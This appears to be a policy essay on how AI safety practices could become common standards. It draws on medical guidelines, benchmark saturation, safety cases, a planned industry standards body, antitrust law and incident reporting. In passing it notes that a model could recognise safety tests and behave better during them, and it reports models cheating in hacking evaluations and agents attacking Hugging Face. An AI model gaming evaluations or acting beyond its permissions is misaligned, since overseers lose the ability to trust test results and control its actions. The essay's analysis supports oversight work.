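Manreet Kanwar and colleagues (2007) compared patients admitted to one hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia in 2003 and in 2005. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8 to 65.8 percent, while the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 75.9 to 58.9 percent. This before-and-after comparison at a single hospital can't prove that the four-hour rule caused the misdiagnoses, but the timing and the incentive both suggest that it did.

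In 2007 the scoring organisations extended the limit to six hours, and Medicare later dropped the measure. Specialist societies instead advised doctors to give the first dose while the patient was still in the emergency department, which keeps the goal of prompt treatment without setting a time limit.

A developer could face the same pressure. If a rule gave companies 24 hours to block every newly reported way around their safeguards, the quickest response might be a crude filter that also refuses harmless questions. The company would meet the deadline, but nobody would be measuring how often users were wrongly refused.

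Medical practices that last longer than the four-hour rule can also be wrong. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice.

| Result | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The practice was no better than, or worse than, a simpler or older one | 146 | 40% |
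| The practice held up | 138 | 38% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

The 40 percent figure may not hold for medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. But doctors already used these practices, and a firm rule would have made many of them harder to abandon.

A practice based on a well-run study can still prove harmful when it is widely adopted, as happened in intensive care. In 2001, a trial at one Belgian hospital found fewer deaths when doctors used insulin to keep patients' blood sugar within a narrow range, and many units adopted the practice. A later trial of about 6,000 patients in several countries found that 27.5 percent died under tight control, compared with 24.9 percent under looser control. The 2001 trial was randomised, so a panel that waited for a randomised trial would still have made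 the mistake. It also needed evidence that the result would hold at other hospitals.

### How quickly AI tests age

AI tests can go out of date much faster than medical evidence. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath set of mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5 percent of the Tier 4 problems. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier *saturated*, meaning that it could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

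Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of the original 50. If a regulator had required an outside review of any model scoring above 50 percent on Tier 4, companies could have argued within a year about which version counted. A few months later, the score would have been little help in identifying which of the leading models most needed review.

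In 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of two coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Together, these flaws made both high and low scores unreliable.

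These benchmarks measure mathematics and programming, and a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might become outdated at a different rate. Still, the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models now mostly pass have lost much of their value, and a rule requiring developers to keep running them would take testers' time away from harder ones.

### What a rule can fix

A panel can reduce these drawbacks and still set a common rule by choosing how much of a practice to make uniform. For example, a rule about biological weapons could standardize any of four things.

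| What the rule fixes | Example | What makes it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Keep the risk of helping an attacker below an agreed level | The public accepts a different level of risk |
| A process | Before release, test the model, have an outsider review the results and record who approved it | Companies release models in a different way |
| A measurement | Report results on a named test, run under set conditions | The test saturates, leaks or proves faulty |
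| A method | Use a particular kind of filter | Attackers get past it, or a better filter appears |

This division is an inference, and real rules often mix the four. It also shows how precise a rule must be to achieve each benefit of uniformity. Comparable results require a fixed measurement, while protection from careless rivals may require only a goal or a process. For either benefit, the panel doesn't need to fix the method unless one is clearly best.

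A recommendation's precision also does not determine its grade. "Every developer must show that its model is safe enough to release" is a standard because it allows no exceptions, even though it does not specify a method. "Developers may use filter X" is very precise but is only an option.

#### Principles and rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to decide how specific a requirement should be. Its scale runs from principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, to rules, such as a 70 mph speed limit. A driver can check in advance whether 75 is legal under the rule but has to use judgement under the principle. However, the rule also allows driving at 70 in thick fog, when that speed is unsafe.

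They place each requirement on the scale separately, since a sensible law can be precise about one practice and general about another. Four questions set the upper limit on precision:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce it?
- How much do companies need to know in advance what the law expects?
- How closely do companies' interests match the purpose of the rule?

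Regulation tends to be more specific than legislation, and voluntary standards more specific than regulation. The right level for adding detail depends on who has the expertise, whose interests fit the purpose, how easily each body can update its text, and whether the body above can oversee the one below.

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine practices from a British government paper of 2023.

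| Practice | Suggested precision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Rather abstract | Thresholds are new, and experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
| Capability tests and *red-teaming* (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Rather abstract | Methods change quickly, and developers know best how to bring out their own models' abilities |
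| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security, including model weights | In the middle | Security experts know a great deal, but details matter and some attacks are specific to AI |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software, less so for models | Existing software programmes offer a pattern, but many flaws in models have no known fix |
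| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific where existing standards fit | Other fields have useful standards, though people can remove some watermarks |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract | Experts disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques will probably change |
| Checking training data | Quite abstract | Nobody fully understands which risks a dataset can create |

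They call the framework "a rather coarse tool" and are unsure of many of the exact positions, some of which may have changed since 2024. Their questions now seem to support a specific rule on checking that a test machine is offline, because the break-ins of 2026 showed the danger and the precaution is simple.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts supervise companies closely, and writing more rules as good practices emerge. This advice depends on seven assumptions, including that risks are changing quickly, that many safety practices are new and that large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Another, which seems the most open to doubt, is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Judging still takes expertise and access to information, which governments can be slow to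 get, as the Medicare break-in showed. Schuett and colleagues accept that a reader who rejects their assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

Regulation can become less precise with time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles in the 1990s. The requirements hadn't prevented serious accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, and the industry found them burdensome. But those regulators had started out with more expertise than the companies, because the US military had first developed the technology, whereas AI regulators have less expertise than AI companies.

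### When a safety case works better than detailed rules

A regulator can leave the method to the developer and still demand a full explanation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend safety cases for this, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind's reviewers must accept before an external release. A safety case has four parts:

- The *objective* defines what counts as safe enough.
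- The *argument* explains why the system meets the objective.
- The *evidence* supports each step of the argument.
- The *scope* states the conditions under which the argument holds.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which a system's yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million. The developer argues that the system lacks the abilities to cause such an event and supports this with test results and outside reviews. An independent reviewer then checks the case before someone decides whether to release the system. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so missing evidence counts against the developer.

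Industries such as energy and transport once relied mainly on rules for designing their products. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that following the rules didn't make companies examine the safety of the whole system. A company could comply with every rule and still overlook a danger the rules didn't cover.

A safety case seems most useful when models differ so much that one method won't suit them all, or when good methods change faster than a regulator can revise its rules. The objective also has to be clear enough for a reviewer to judge whether the developer has met it, and the reviewer needs enough skill and authority to reject a bad argument. For a simple duty that everyone understands, such as reporting an accident within 15 days, a rule is better than having each company justify its own deadline.

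Safety cases can also give false assurance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Under GRADE, that evidence would rate as low or very low.

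A developer may be able to show that a model fails a set of biology tests, but no known method converts those failures into a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, the objective in the sketch. A reviewer who accepts such a number may be accepting a guess that looks precise. Safety cases are also hard to compare because each developer can make a different argument. To compare models, a regulator could require every safety case to include results from one common test, without basing the decision on that test alone.

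### What companies' frameworks and formal standards leave out

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It finds that the frameworks and the standards have nearly opposite strengths.

Companies' frameworks name the dangers to test for and the AI abilities that trigger more safeguards, but they often don't explain why a threshold is where it is or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. As a result, a reader can't tell whether a company's "high" level for cyberattacks represents a much larger risk than its "high" level for biological weapons.

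Under the formal standards, an organisation should provide those explanations by defining risk, justifying its criteria and checking whether its controls work. In aviation, the criterion is that equipment failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. But the general standards for managing risk seldom name particular techniques, and they were not written with today's most capable AI models in mind. Two of the main ones also don't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, though some companies' frameworks do.

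The standards change slowly too. ISO reviews its standards every 5 years, and the review period at IEC, the other main international body, can range from 3 to 12 years. FrontierMath's hardest level lasted about 14 months, so a regulator could go through four such tests before ISO's first review.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards' rigour with the frameworks' AI-specific measures. A formal standard could contain the requirements that go out of date slowly, such as a duty to justify thresholds and record decisions. A separate document, which experts update several times a year, could name the current tests. The comparison covers only what the documents contain, so it can't show whether combining them would prevent more harm than using standards or frameworks alone.

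### Can a regulator enforce a vague rule?

If the law sets only a principle, such as keeping risk "acceptable", a company can call almost any risk acceptable, and a regulator that disagrees may spend years in court. Companies that can't predict the outcome may spend too much on precautions, or gamble on spending too little. Schuett and colleagues concede that principles usually cost more to enforce and offer companies less certainty, and that regulators can apply them arbitrarily.

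Courts regularly enforce general duties, though. Judge Hand found the owners of the tug *T.J. Hooper* negligent for not equipping it with a working radio, even though no statute required one. But he ruled after the barges had sunk, and a judgment after a biological attack would come much too late. If a principle is meant to prevent a catastrophe, someone has to apply it before the model is released.

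A law could leave the choice of safeguards open but set precise duties, such as submitting a safety case 30 days before release, with complete test records and the name of the executive who approved it. A regulator can easily tell whether a company has met those duties. It still has to judge whether the safety case is sound, but it has the company's argument and test records to work from. Schuett and colleagues suggest giving regulators investigative powers and possibly placing some regulators permanently in developers' offices, though regulators who work beside a company every day may become too sympathetic to it.

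Precise rules can also be hard to enforce, because a company can pass the required test while defeating the rule's purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model could likewise recognise a standard safety test and behave better during it than afterwards.

A law can also combine a general duty with an approved but optional method of meeting it, much as the EU's AI Act does with harmonised standards. This gives cautious companies certainty and leaves room for better methods. But if lawyers advise every company to use the approved method because it is safer in court, it becomes the standard in practice, and companies are again locked into one method.

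A principle amounts to self-regulation if the regulator lacks the staff to read a safety case or the power to reject one. A crude rule that an ordinary inspector can check may then protect the public better, even if it is sometimes wrong.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

A panel that expects its advice to become outdated can decide in advance when to revisit it. A *review date* leaves the rule in force until someone changes it, while an *expiry clause* ends it unless someone renews it. The choice matters when the people responsible are busy or can't agree, because the rule then stays in force under a review date but lapses under an expiry clause.

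Medical guidelines give a rough idea of how often standards need review. Paul Shekelle and colleagues (2001) examined 17 clinical guidelines from a US agency created by a 1989 law. They estimated that about 1 in 10 were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, so they advised reviewing guidelines every three years. A standard that requires a specific AI test would need review much more often, perhaps every year, while a duty to notify victims of a security breach could probably go five years without review.

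Events can be a better trigger for review than dates. A panel could promise to reconsider a test within 60 days if a model scores above 90 percent, if an audit finds many faulty questions, or if a model that passed later causes serious harm. It would still need a fixed review date, since a test can become useless without anyone noticing.

Expiry clauses are risky for important protections. In July 2023 the US Congress let the legal authority for a security programme at high-risk chemical plants expire. Federal inspectors could no longer enforce its requirements at more than 3,000 sites, although nobody had shown that the terrorist threat had passed. A company that expects a rule to lapse may also delay spending on compliance, and each renewal gives opponents a new chance to weaken the rule.

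A panel can avoid much of this by setting an expiry date only for the parts of a rule that are likely to go out of date. Suppose a rule requires developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and names a test that counts as adequate until the end of 2027. If the panel fails to renew that test, developers must still check for this risk, but each has to show that whatever it uses instead is good enough. Developers would then have a reason to help find a replacement before the deadline, to avoid each having to make that case alone.

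## Who should apply the criteria

When a named biology test comes up for renewal, someone has to judge whether it is still good enough, and two careful panels could disagree. One might renew it, reasoning that a model that fails the test can't guide a beginner, while the other might drop it because models may recognise the test and hide what they can do.

Larger decisions leave even more room for judgement. For example, a rule might give outside testers 30 days with each new model before its release. Engineers who work for developers can estimate what a month's delay costs, and they may give that figure more weight than a benefit nobody has measured. Biosecurity researchers may give the benefit more weight. Both groups can follow GRADE correctly, since it doesn't specify how much delay an uncertain reduction in risk is worth.

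### Medicine's rules for panels

The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) sets eight standards for guideline panels. Four of them deal with who decides and how openly:

- *Conflicts of interest.* Members should preferably have none. If a panel can't do without some experts who have conflicts, those experts should be a minority and the chair should not be one of them. Members should sell investments that the advice could affect, and funders should have no part in writing it.
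- *Membership.* A panel needs doctors, experts in research methods and people whom the advice will affect, including patients or former patients.
- *Published reasons.* For each recommendation, the panel explains the benefits and harms, the quality of the evidence, and how far values and opinion influenced the decision. It also describes any disagreements.
- *Outside review.* Reviewers from all the interested groups comment on a draft, and so can the public. The panel keeps a written record of how it responded.

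Panels often failed to meet such rules. Justin Kung and colleagues (2012) checked 114 guidelines against 18 points from the Institute's standards, and the median guideline met 8. Where guidelines included enough information to tell, 71 percent of chairs had a conflict of interest.

The effect of conflicts on the advice is less certain. In a 2020 review in the *BMJ*, Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues compared guidelines, committee reports and articles by authors with and without financial ties to drug and device companies. Documents by authors with ties were 1.26 times as likely to favour the product. The ratio was the same for the 86 guidelines alone, but its confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no difference among guidelines. Companies may also seek out experts who already like their products, in which case the money didn't cause the opinion.

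The kind of financial tie an adviser has seems to affect their bias. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15 years of votes by advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration. She estimated that advisers with ties only to the company under review had a 63 percent chance of voting in its favour, compared with 52 percent for advisers without ties. Advisers who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. An employee of one AI company resembles an adviser with ties to only one company. A consultant who works for all the AI companies might judge fairly between them but still favour the industry over the public.

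Limiting conflicted members to a minority protects a panel less than it seems to. If four of nine members work for AI companies and vote together, they need only one more vote for a majority. If the other five vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, the four will win 97 percent of the time. In 2015 the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline organisations, adopted the stricter principle that nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.

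Reputation can bias people's judgment, as money can. METR introduced the idea of company safety policies, so its researchers' reputations would be at stake if a panel assessed whether those policies work.

### A body run by the developers

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most capable models. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide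 slowdown if dangers grew.

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The industry pays for it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it, and public members outnumber industry members on its board. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

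The current plan leaves out the government's role. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft White House order for a body with federal oversight failed to win enough support within the administration. A Chinese account of the same events, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI oversight. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

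OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people who said the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In early December 2026, it still appeared to be a plan. Some websites describe it as already operating, but no company announcement or reliable news report seems to confirm that.

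The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The working group had not settled whether the body would also test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. No one had explained how the body would punish a company that broke its rules. Unlike a broker, an AI company could leave, and if the three founders split the costs equally, expelling one would cost the body a third of its income.

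According to 李, the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The body would set the capability level at which its rules apply to these developers, so three companies could decide when their rivals need testing. The working group had discussed prominent outsiders for the top posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but hadn't approached all of them. An independent chair would help, but the founders would still control the body's funding.

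The companies have a good argument for taking part because they know the most. They have the computing power for large tests and learn first about many failures. For example, outsiders learned from Anthropic how little the quick biology tests now reveal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also argues that coordination would give companies enough time to work safely, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. But a panel can hear the companies' evidence without letting them vote.

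### What the White House accord leaves open

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is a separate attempt at common rules. Each company promises to maintain "robust internal controls" over its models, have an internal team check them, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards, so Meta, Nvidia and xAI will take part alongside the three companies planning their own body.

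The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, broadly welcomes the accord, partly because the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break a public promise. But Cato asks who will decide whether controls are "robust", what the penalties are and whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Smaller companies did not help write the commitments. A new developer that never signed could ignore them unless courts came to treat them as industry custom.

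Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed on deadlines with the government on 3 December. They will form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and have "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a minimum to check against. It is also unclear whether the minimum will be the same at every company.

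It "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

### Governments and standards organisations

A government institute such as CAISI doesn't sell models and answers at least indirectly to the public, but it also answers to politicians. Trump has called warnings about AI risks "hoaxes", and officials who work for him might hesitate to say publicly that a danger is serious. The Council on Foreign Relations article also notes that testers get access to models one release at a time, at the company's discretion and under a confidentiality agreement. Some members of the industry working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for the growing amount of testing.

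A legislature can compel developers to provide access. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that expert advisers to California's governor recommended in November that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state would still need people who can judge the quality of the tests.

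Formal standards organisations are already working on AI safety. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) describes an international document on testing language models and a European standard on AI risk management. Gealy, who works for the non-profit SaferAI, edits the first and co-edits the second, so the person in charge of a draft need not work for a developer.

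Open procedures don't always keep companies with a financial stake from controlling a decision. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, which writes an electrical code that many American states adopt, was due to vote on whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that this conduct was not immune from competition law.

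The table compares the three kinds of organisation. The last row is an inference.

| | Planned industry body | Government institute | Formal standards organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Mostly developers, under Hassabis's proposal | Taxpayers | Often members' fees and sales of documents |
| Who decides | Not yet announced | Officials | Members, by consensus |
| Knowledge of the newest models | Direct, if the founders share it | Whatever companies disclose or the law compels | Whatever committee members bring |
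| Likely bias | Towards the founders | Towards the government's current policy | Towards those who can afford to attend |

Other organisations, such as stock exchanges, may also set rules. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has filed proposed standards with the SEC that would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). But exchanges normally make rules only for the companies listed on them, and a developer could list elsewhere.

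### Safety cooperation or a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few large companies writing them. Leland's model, in which an industry's own standard keeps out cheaper competitors, gives his objection some support.

Cohere has a financial interest in avoiding rules that burden small developers, but it doesn't oppose all common standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere joined OpenAI, Anthropic and six governments in a declaration that commits signatories to common technical standards.

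Anthropic's Dario Amodei set off much of the dispute with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he gave two main reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which leaves safety researchers less time between generations. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that existing safeguards were inadequate.

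Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside companies, then coordination between companies, then global cooperation. He wrote that for the second step, the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A company that slows down alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. Amodei thinks regulating every leading American developer would work best because it would also bind those that refuse to cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. He seems to want voluntary coordination mainly as a substitute until such a law exists.

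Three days after the essay appeared, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said the combination would protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A month earlier, he had called competition between model developers healthy and pointed to their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreement to slow down would reduce that kind of competition.

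Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei could therefore be sincere about the danger and still profit from a slowdown.

### What American competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development could count as a limit on output.

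If a *standards development organisation* faces an antitrust suit over its work on standards, a federal statute (15 U.S.C. 4302) requires the court to apply the rule of reason rather than treat the work as illegal per se. This rule covers only organisations that offer openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, so it probably wouldn't cover a closed group of three companies.

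The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. It also doesn't cover fixing prices, dividing up markets or swapping commercial information that the standard doesn't reasonably require. Even a qualifying organisation can lose a case under the rule of reason.

The table applies these rules to actions AI companies might take. It draws mainly on Felstead's analysis and the statute, and a court could disagree.

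| Conduct | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Companies warn one another about a new kind of cyberattack | Low. US antitrust agencies have said that companies may share cybersecurity information. |
| A qualifying organisation writes a common test | Fairly low for the organisation, if the procedure is fair |
| Each company decides for itself to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses at all of them | Uncertain, because one company's failed test limits another's output |
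| Companies sign an agreement to pause together | High |
| A statute orders every company to pause | Low, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

Safety may not excuse an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages if the company lost.

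OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, doesn't think the three companies need a waiver to talk about safety. He and Amodei could both be right, since comparing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing when to train the next model. The planned standards body could do most of its announced work without an exemption if it adopted open procedures. The slowdown Amodei wants would be much harder to arrange under current law.

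Antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Officials can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under existing law.

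### When a verdict deserves trust

The conditions below adapt the 2011 medical rules to these problems. They are an inference, and nobody has tested them on a panel that judges AI safety practices.

1. Developers give evidence and comment on drafts but don't vote on the grade. Everyone who does vote discloses shares, research funding and any role in inventing the practice.
2. The members include people who can speak for the public, and the panel hears from small companies and open-model developers as well as the leaders.
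3. The panel publishes its judgement on variation, evidence and the gains and costs of uniformity before it chooses a grade. A reader who rejects one judgement can then see whether the verdict still stands.
4. No AI company pays for the work of defining "safe" or "tested". The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends this separation and would let industry money pay for shared testing tools. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.
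5. The panel can demand test records, including failed tests. If a company refuses, the panel publishes the refusal and lowers its confidence in that company's evidence.
6. The panel answers outside reviewers in writing, and people who didn't write the verdict hear appeals against it.
7. Neither a company nor a minister can block publication or dismiss members because of what they decide.

Meeting these conditions takes time and money, and a panel can't meet them all during an emergency. It could issue temporary advice, name the conditions it skipped and set a date for a full review.

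A panel that meets every condition can still be wrong. One inexpensive check is to give two panels with different members the same evidence on a few practices and have them grade the practices separately. If both call quick incident reporting a standard but disagree about the 30 days of outside testing, the verdict on testing depends partly on who is on the panel. The panels could then compare reasons, and one that has overlooked evidence can correct its grade. If they still disagree because they weigh a month's delay differently, a legislature should decide how much the delay matters.

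## Sorting eight AI safety practices by the criteria

Two panels can compare their reasons only if they have answered the same questions, so the procedure below puts the criteria in a fixed order. If one panel is adding up what a safety test costs while the other is still asking whether the test works, their grades may differ without anyone learning why. The procedure is the author's inference from the medical and economic sources, and another order might work as well.

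1. Do developers' practices differ without good reason, or do they all share an obvious gap? If neither is true, a common rule has nothing to fix and the practice stays an *option*.
2. How certain is the evidence that the practice reduces harm? If certainty is high or moderate, go straight to question 4.
3. If certainty is low, is there another good reason to act? The panel checks GRADE's five exceptions, and also whether the advice is so plainly right that a trial would be pointless. If one of these fits only partly, the grade can't go above *guideline*. If none fits, the answer is *further research*, provided a feasible study could settle the matter and the harm is serious enough to justify paying for it. Otherwise the practice is an *option*.
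4. Does the gain from having every developer do the same thing exceed the cost of a common rule, including the risk of lock-in? The panel weighs that cost as the people exposed to the harm would if they understood it. If the gain is too small, the practice is an *option*.
5. How precise must the wording be to achieve that gain? The panel fixes no more than it has to. If practically no developer would have a good reason to depart from that wording, the result is a *standard*. If some would, it is a *guideline*.

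The parts of a practice can receive different grades.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test their models before release, and that it would be insane not to. He worries more about whether a bad result would change what a company does.

Their methods differ. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report on its members' practices, describes three common kinds of assessment:

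- A *relative capability assessment* compares the new model's scores with those of an earlier model that the company judged safe.
- A *bottleneck assessment* checks for an ability that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory skill.
- A *threat simulation* has people work through a harmless version of an attack, some with the model and some without it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was close to this.

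A company can start with the simple comparison and move to the more demanding assessments only if the comparison can't rule out danger. The Forum lists expected capabilities, deployment plans and resource constraints among the reasons developers choose different methods. Expected capabilities and deployment plans can justify a lighter test, but a tight budget can't if the model is as capable as a rival's.

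The certainty of the evidence decides the grade here. The author earlier gave a moderate certainty rating to the claim that tests reveal what a model can answer, and a very low one to the claim that they prevent attacks. Even the moderate rating may be too high for tests of agents. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It has also found that an agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power, so a score means little unless the tester states how much the agent was allowed to use.

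The case for testing holds despite this weak evidence because a developer can't choose suitable safeguards for a model without knowing what it can do. This supports a duty to look for dangerous abilities, but not a duty to use any particular test. Since some models clearly lack the knowledge to be dangerous in a given field, the author grades testing as a guideline. A developer would test for each grave danger or explain why it hadn't, and would include one common test so that outsiders could compare results.

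A guideline that named more tests than that would quickly become outdated. The Forum's list of commonly used tests included SWE-bench, whose best-known version OpenAI stopped recommending a year later.

A large trial showing that test scores predict what beginners can do in a laboratory would justify raising the grade to a standard. If the scores did not predict this, the panel would have to find a different test.

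### Reporting incidents and near-misses

Developers took very different amounts of time to find or report their incidents in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had delays, and TechRadar reported that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The risks don't seem to explain these delays.

Governments are asking developers to disclose more. In their October practices, the American agencies invite developers to share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, to inform the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Britain plans to go further by amending a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near-misses, though ministers are still working out many of the details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government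 Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

Uniformity matters more for reporting than for any of the other seven practices. Suppose one developer records a near-miss whenever a firewall blocks an agent and reports 4,000 in a year. Another records one only when an employee has to step in, and reports 12. Nobody can tell from these counts which company is safer, and the one that reports more may get worse press. If both used the same definition and reported how many tests they ran, outsiders could compare their rates. The NIST workshop in May, which had more than 400 participants, recommended common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov.

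Reporting an incident that affects outsiders should be a standard. The developer would tell the victims and notify a public authority on a common form by a fixed deadline. Telling victims is plainly right and doesn't need to be tested first. The common form makes it possible to count incidents.

Near-miss reporting is better suited to a guideline. The agencies' definition depends on whether an incident was "reasonably foreseeable", and two honest engineers could disagree about that. A strict duty to report might also discourage companies from looking for near-misses, because they can't be required to report what they never recorded. A year-long pilot among several developers would help test the practice's value. If one company's reports regularly led others to fix the same weakness, near-miss reporting could become a standard too.

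### Containing agents during training and testing

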